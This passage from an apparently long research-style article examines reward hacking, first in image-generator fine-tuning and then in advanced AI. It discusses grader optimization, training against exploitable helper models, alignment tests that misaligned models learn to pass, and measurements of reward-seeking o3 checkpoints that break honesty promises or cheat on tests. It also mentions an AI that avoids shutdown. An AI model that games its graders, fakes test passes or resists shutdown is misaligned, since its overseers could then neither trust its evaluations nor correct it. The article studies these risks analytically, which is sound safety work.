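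| Training method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT-LV, flattened | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL, flattened | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

Flattening raised all three scores for every method. With plain AlignProp, PickScore fell below the untrained generator's level while the training reward rose, and flattening reversed this. Kim and Sim conclude that flattening reduces reward hacking.

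But flattening also raised the training reward, so these comparisons are not at equal proxy scores. A straight line between the results for plain DRaFT-LV and plain ReFL can roughly correct for this. At an HPSv2.1 score of 32.02, the line gives a PickScore of 21.49 and an ImageReward of 0.55. Flattened AlignProp scored 21.53 and 0.53, very close to the line. Most of the improvement in this table could therefore come from better optimization of the proxy, with little change in how much the other scores rise for a given rise in the proxy score.

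Results for SDXL on the same prompts are more favourable to flattening. Flattened ReFL and a plain version of another gradient method, DRTune, had similar HPSv2.1 scores (32.66 and 32.36), but flattened ReFL had a higher PickScore (23.08 against 22.78). On a second set of prompts, again at similar training scores, flattened ReFL had a higher PickScore but a lower ImageReward score. Overall, the evidence that flattening helps at equal proxy scores is mixed.

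PickScore is also a weak check on HPSv2, because both reward models started from the same pretrained network and may share errors. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images, but they describe this study as too small for definitive conclusions. They did not test flattening with policy gradients. That test would help show whether the benefit of flattening depends on following the reward model's gradient.

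### Optimizing the starting noise

Gradient methods can also change the starting noise instead of the generator's weights. DOODL backpropagates the reward through the whole denoising chain to the starting noise x_T, adjusts the noise, and generates the image again. ReNO does the same for one-step generators, which makes it much faster. Both methods have to repeat the optimization for every prompt.

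DOODL gives the cleanest comparison with best-of-n. Under DDIM, the starting noise determines the image, and both methods search the same set of starting noises, best-of-n at random and DOODL by gradient. Neither changes the generator, and every result is an image the generator could have produced. As in other latent-space searches, only large gradient steps should behave very differently from sampling.

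In their version of DOODL, Clark and colleagues rescaled the noise to its usual length after each step. This is a limited safeguard, because the noise can still turn towards the gradient. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, Stable Diffusion's starting noise has 16,384 components and is typically about 128 units long. If the score is linear in the noise, best-of-60 raises it by about 2.3 standard deviations. Turning a typical noise vector one degree towards the gradient has about the same effect, and turning it ten degrees raises the score by 22 standard deviations. Sampling would essentially never find the noise at ten degrees, even though its length is normal.

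Clark and colleagues included both methods as baselines on HPSv2, but their 20 gradient steps took about as long as generating 60 images, while best-of-n chose among only 16. Best-of-60 would equalize the compute. They also judged both methods by HPSv2, the score that each was optimizing, so the comparison shows how far each method raised the score but not how much it exploited the scorer's errors. To compare exploitation, people could rate images from the two methods that have equal HPSv2 scores, taking the gradient-optimized images from the first few steps, when best-of-n can still match their scores.

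## What the difference means for training advanced AI on proxies

Garrabrant's 2019 question, which led to the toy experiment with small neural networks, came from a practical worry that developers who train AI systems to satisfy a learned model of human approval may no longer be able to use human approval to check the results. The same issue comes up in other arguments about training advanced AI with other measures, including tests of whether a system is aligned (pursues what its developers intend).

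### Approval as a filter and as a target

Garrabrant compared two ways to design a rocket. In the first, an AI system optimizes designs to meet a written specification, and people look through the results until they find one they approve of. In the second, developers also build an accurate model of a human judge, and the AI system optimizes for both the specification and the judge's predicted approval. People then choose a design in the same way as before.

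Garrabrant was more worried about the second procedure. People can reject designs in both, but in the second, every design they see comes from a search for designs they will approve. That search could exploit differences between the model and real people. Even with a perfect model, it could find designs that people approve of but shouldn't. Garrabrant wanted to reserve approval as a test set, like the examples a developer holds back from training to measure performance accurately.

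Selecting designs partly on human approval can improve them, but it also makes approval overstate their quality. Suppose a design has true quality V, a specification score of V + W₁, and a human approval score of V + W₂, where V, W₁ and W₂ are independent standard normal variables. If an AI system picks a design four standard deviations above average on the specification alone, the design's expected true quality and expected approval are both 2.83, so approval is still an unbiased measure of quality. If the system instead picks a design four standard deviations above average on the sum of the two scores, expected true quality rises to 3.27, but expected approval rises to 4.90.

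With mild errors like these, the second procedure produces a better rocket but makes the inspection less reliable. It can also produce a worse rocket if approval has large, rare errors, for example on designs that include a message that wins people over.

One respondent doubted that developers using the first procedure would sample a huge number of designs, and expected them to revise the specification after a few rejections and try again. Each revision responds to human approval, so the process optimizes for approval to some extent, but a few dozen revisions are a very weak search. Another respondent suggested scoring the finished designs with a learned model of approval and sending only the high scorers to a person. If one design in 1,000 passes, this filter has the same limit as best-of-1,000, so very rare deceptive designs would stay rare.

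The reply that local search might be safer depends on the claim that working rockets have many nearly working rockets around them. The reply compares local search to water flowing downhill in the United States. Water from a random starting point is much more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower. A rocket that spells out a message to its judge would be like Death Valley, an extreme optimum that few paths lead to.

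This argument assumes that the search makes small changes without predicting how the judge will react. An AI system that can predict how people react could work out the persuasive message first and then design a rocket around it, without passing through any intermediate designs. The breadth of the basin around working rockets would then offer little protection.

### Searching for plans that a grader rates highly

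In some proposals for safe AI, an actor proposes plans and a grader estimates how good their results would be. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this arrangement gives the actor an incentive to trick the grader. If the developers want diamonds and the actor aims to find the plan with the highest rating, a plan that tricks the grader into an enormous estimate serves the actor's aim better than one that produces many diamonds. Turner calls this grader optimization. The grader can be part of the AI system's own reasoning, so the problem can arise without tampering with equipment.

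He illustrates it with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. The boy gains by fooling her if he cares about what she would judge to be hard work, but not if he cares about working hard.

The danger grows with the number of plans searched. Twenty steps with ten options each give 10²⁰ possible plans. If one in a trillion gets an undeserved high score from the grader, a search over all of them covers 100 million such plans, and it returns one if any of them outscores the best plan that the grader scores correctly. Best-of-1,000 on randomly drawn plans would include such a plan only about once in a billion searches.

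Turner thinks that people don't plan by exhaustive search. He says he usually considers at most three plans, and that his choice depends mostly on the habits of thought that produce them. Someone who thinks of three plans and picks the one that feels best is in effect doing best-of-3, which Turner doesn't count as grader optimization. He also concedes that a grader can be safe if it only approves a few plans that people have written in advance, though such a grader can't help find new ones.

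Commenters objected that limited search goes wrong too. People fall for scams and cults after considering only a few ideas, and an AI system as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does. Turner accepted that any agent can make such mistakes, but he expected an agent that cares about diamonds to avoid plans likely to fool it, while a grader optimizer would look for plans that fool its grader. This difference is real, but it doesn't establish how often the first agent would fail.

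Another critic thought planning might be too useful to give up, in which case researchers will have to make the search for high-scoring plans safe. One commenter proposed replacing the strict maximum with a softer rule that favors high-scoring plans but doesn't always pick the top one. As with soft best-of-n, this helps little when an error is large. If an AI system with the wrong goals estimates that avoiding shutdown is vastly better than accepting it, the softer rule still chooses to avoid shutdown.

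Another objection is that giving an AI system the goal directly leads to a similar problem. Suppose a system that cares about diamonds finds a cheaper process that leaves impurities. To decide whether the product still counts as diamond, it has to consider borderline cases of its own concept, where that concept is most likely to differ from what people meant. The critic concluded that both designs are subject to Goodhart's law and that it's unclear which is better. Turner's defenders replied that only the grader optimizer has a reason to welcome errors in its own standard.

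Turner says that he is describing how a finished agent thinks, and that he does not object to grading behaviour during training. This is the most important qualification to his argument when choosing between training methods. A policy gradient strengthens whatever computations led to a high score, and these need not include any thought about the score. For example, one of his defenders noted that an agent trained on human ratings to do a backflip can learn a procedure for backflips without learning anything about the raters.

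Turner's argument therefore shows why both PPO and best-of-n become more dangerous if the generator itself starts aiming for high ratings, but it does not show that PPO is more dangerous than best-of-n.

### Training one system against a vulnerable helper

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says that most proposals for aligning a main AI system use helper models to train or check it. It argues that if a helper supplies the training signal, training rewards the main system for exploiting the helper's weaknesses, whether or not the main system represents the helper.

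The essay's best guess is that a moderately well-resourced attacker can exploit every current machine-learning system that performs a non-trivial task. Its evidence includes an adversary that FAR.AI's researchers trained against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games, so KataGo's excellent average play had not made it robust. The essay gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve this problem before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that they never will.

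The table gives the essay's subjective ratings of several approaches. Amplification means letting a model trained by imitation consult copies of itself to reach better answers.

| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI-assisted oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
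| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation with amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools used only for auditing | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The table has no rows for best-of-n or reward backpropagation, but the same two factors, incentive and access, apply to both. Backpropagation combines a strong incentive with the most detailed access the essay considers, while PPO provides the same incentive with access only to scores. Under best-of-n, fooling the helper once doesn't teach the generator how to do it again.

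A particular method may not reach a weakness even if one exists. Kwa and colleagues' gradient-guided search found an exploit in the Starling reward model, but the exploit was too improbable and scored too low to matter under an ordinary KL penalty. A Go adversary, by contrast, can play any legal move, however strange. FAR.AI's argument is strongest for long training runs that do little to keep the main system near its starting point.

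Retraining the helper on human corrections can reduce the risk, but the main system may find new weaknesses in the helper faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool the people too. According to the essay, helpers are safer when developers use them only for evaluation. Even then, developers optimize against the helper to some extent if they abort training runs or change settings based on its results, just as researchers can overfit to a test set they consult too often.

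### Training on an alignment test or rejecting models that fail it

A developer with a test for misalignment can train models to pass it, or keep the test out of training and discard models that fail. Discarding models is a form of sampling in which each candidate is a whole training run.

An example from an online debate between alignment researchers shows why it matters whether developers use a test to select models or to train them. Suppose 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Among 100 runs, nine aligned and nine misaligned models pass on average, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Suppose also that every misaligned model that fails could pass after a small change to its weights. Training on the test would probably make that change without making the model aligned. Nearly every model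 would then pass, and each would have only about a 10% chance of being aligned.

The same thing can happen with people. Someone who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker could stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence. The first to succeed probably speaks French. If the donor instead puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, passers-by can look up the translation, so a correct answer is no longer evidence that they speak French.

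If A means that a model is aligned and T means that it passes, Bayes' rule gives

odds(A | T) = [P(T | A) / P(T | not A)] · odds(A)

Rejection leaves both factors on the right unchanged. The first factor measures how informative the test is and equals 9 in the example. Training on the test can reduce it to 1 by teaching misaligned models to pass as often as aligned ones.

Rejecting models that fail the test also means more training. Only 18% of runs pass in the example, so a developer needs 5.6 full training runs on average to get one model. Adding a second, independent test of the same quality would raise the chance that a passing model is aligned to 90%, but it would also raise the average to 11 runs. A developer who can do only one run has an 82% chance of getting a model that fails, and only about 1% of failing models are aligned.

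Testing early could save most of this compute. If the test were equally informative a tenth of the way through training, rejecting failures at that point would reduce the average compute from 5.6 full runs to about 1.5. The less capable model at that stage may also be worse at faking a pass, but its aims could still change during the rest of training.

These figures are for independent runs, but a developer who uses similar methods each time is likely to repeat the same mistakes. Suppose there's a 50% chance that alignment is fairly easy and each run has a 20% chance of success, and a 50% chance that it's so hard that every run fails. The average chance of success is still 10%. But if the developer keeps trying until a model passes, the chance that this model is aligned is 35%, down from 50% with independent runs, because a misaligned model will eventually pass even in the hard case. Each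 failed run should make the developer more doubtful about the whole approach.

Training on the test is better when it makes aligned models common enough to compensate for the information lost when models learn to pass it. If it raised their share from 10% to 60%, every model might pass, but each would have a 60% chance of being aligned, and the developer would need only one run. This could happen if training for honest answers early on, before the model can fake them, shaped aims that persisted. If training on the test raised the share only to 30%, rejecting models that fail would still be more likely to produce an aligned model, for developers who could afford the extra runs.

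Some evidence suggests that training on good behaviour can have broad effects. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic situations designed to develop traits such as truthfulness and fairness, then tested the models on more than 50 benchmarks. The models did better on over 80% of the benchmarks than a baseline trained with equal compute. This result makes it less likely that they had learned only to pass one test. It is weaker evidence about their aims, because a model that tries to please its grader could also do well on many benchmarks.

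The small distance between passing and failing models also does not determine whether a weak penalty for failing the test will turn failing misaligned models into passing ones. The penalty may be enough if the rest of training favours neither behaviour, but it may change little if the rest of training strongly favours behaviour that fails.

A developer can also use the test on small, disposable runs to find out which training methods work, then train the final model with the best one. This somewhat favors models that fool the test, but choosing one of 20 runs makes any kind of model at most 20 times as likely. If one run in 1,000 fools the test by accident, the chosen run does so at most 2% of the time.

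### When the generator aims at the grader

These limits on sampling depend on what the generator already produces. Best-of-n is mild because outputs that exploit the evaluator are usually rare in the base distribution. A generator that infers what the evaluator rewards and tailors its answers to match could produce such outputs in its first few samples.

Alex Meinke, a researcher at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026). Reward hacking is a kind of behavior, while reward-seeking is a reason for behaving some way. A reward-seeking model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on its conclusion. A well-known game-playing program hacked its reward by steering a boat in circles to collect points, but it wasn't seeking reward because it had no concept of one. Conversely, a coding model would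 be seeking reward without hacking it if it considered faking its test results but solved the problem properly because it decided that a grader would probably notice.

The two motives in the coding example lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented memos, news articles and other documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. A second copy got documents with these preferences reversed. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure is

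logit R(grader prefers it, users don't) − logit R(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

where logit R = log[R/(1 − R)]. The conflict between the two parties matters. A model that learned only about the grader's preference might infer that users shared it, and follow it to please them. As a check, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time.

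They then applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The model's average tendency to side with the grader across 14 coding tests rose during the run. Results on comparisons that did not involve the grader changed much less. In another test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise of honesty. The table shows how often it did so.

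| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards task completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the earlier checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 at the later one. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. So training that rewards a model for exploiting one evaluator may also make it more inclined to please others.

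The trend in o3 varied between tests and comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always measurably increase reward-seeking.

### Which traits reinforcement learning favours

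A short calculation shows how training can spread a trait that nobody rewards directly. In the idealized policy gradient described earlier, a small step multiplies each output's probability by 1 + η(U − Ū). The average level z̄ of any trait z therefore changes by

Δz̄ = η · Cov(z, U)

which is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that is either present or absent, with a share p of outputs showing it and scoring g higher on average than the rest, the covariance is p(1 − p)g.

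*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a small artificial policy. The reward depended on an action's hidden quality, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes. The trait could not change if no available action showed it.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related rule to predict how behaviours change during reinforcement learning. The log-odds of a behaviour grow at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)g, so a behaviour present in 1% of samples gains about nine times more slowly than one present in 10%. A behaviour's initial frequency and reward advantage together predicted changes better than frequency alone. The report also finds that reward levels off near the best score among k samples for each prompt. In that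 regime, reinforcement learning mostly increases the frequency of behaviours that best-of-k could already find.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make misaligned traits spread. They argue that such measurements give researchers a shared way to test the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits become more common.

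One of these arguments, from the forum post *Physics of RL*, is that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The Beam rule suggests why. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts out in 1% of samples there, reward-seeking starts out in 0.01% of samples everywhere, and both raise the score equally. If K environments share a fixed budget, the trick benefits from 1/K of the updates and reward-seeking from all of them, so reward-seeking gains faster from the start if K is above 100. If reward-seeking began ten times rarer, it would need ten times as many environments. The post's own toy model has a similar threshold, and with enough variety, reward-seeking wins there even if it starts out very rare.

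This calculation assumes that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over fully to the others, which may not happen in real networks. It also doesn't show which motive will spread. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that reward-seeking is plausible because it's a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning, but that the same is true of several other motives that training might favour equally.

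### Best-of-n from a reward-seeking model

If an ordinary generator produces an exploit once in a million samples, best-of-16 returns it at most 0.0016% of the time. But a set of 16 samples from a reward-seeking generator that attempts an exploit in 20% of its samples contains at least one attempt 97% of the time, and best-of-n returns an attempt whenever one scores highest. Selection still makes no output more than n times as likely, but this limit doesn't help when the output is already common. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two checkpoints from the o3 run took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of cases. At a rate of 40%, even a set of four samples would include such an action 87% of the time.

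Selection still doesn't change the average true score among outputs with the same proxy score. Reward-seeking can lower that average before selection begins, so comparing best-of-n outputs with unselected samples from the same generator wouldn't reveal this drop. To detect it, a researcher would have to compare outputs with equal proxy scores from a reward-seeking generator and from one that doesn't seek reward.

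A reward-seeking generator can also mispredict what the evaluator rewards. If it predicts that long answers score well when the evaluator gives short ones higher scores, its long answers will score badly and selection will discard them. But if its predictions vary across samples, a larger n makes it more likely that one of them is right.

If the evaluator rewards the right behaviour, reward-seeking can improve the candidates. When the documents said the grader rewarded honesty, the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in 9% of cases and the earlier checkpoint in 24%. Best-of-n with a good evaluator of honesty might therefore do better with the late model. Meinke warns that this good behaviour lasts only while the model expects competent oversight. Best-of-n provides no protection once the developer stops using it, or on questions where the evaluator is easy to fool.

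Reward-seeking also weakens the safeguard of keeping an evaluator out of training and using it only for best-of-n selection, as in Garrabrant's first procedure. A generator that has learned to please graders in general may try to work out what this evaluator prefers, even without having trained against it. The developer can make that harder by revealing little about the evaluator, but *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cautions against relying on secrecy, since human researchers have fooled many systems without access to their internals.

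Rejecting models that fail an alignment test has the same problem. In the earlier example, if misaligned models recognize what the test rewards and pass 90% of the time instead of 10%, the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at 10%, however many runs the developer discards. Training on the test may not help either, because the model might learn only what graders check in that setting. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training generalized significantly worse when a model was more aware of its graders.

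The case for best-of-n as the milder method is therefore strongest when the generator was trained mainly by imitation. Such training does little to teach a generator to please graders, so its exploits are more likely to be rare accidents. FAR.AI's essay puts the limit of imitation at around human performance. To exceed that with best-of-n, a developer has to rely on selection for the improvement or accept a generator trained with more reinforcement learning.
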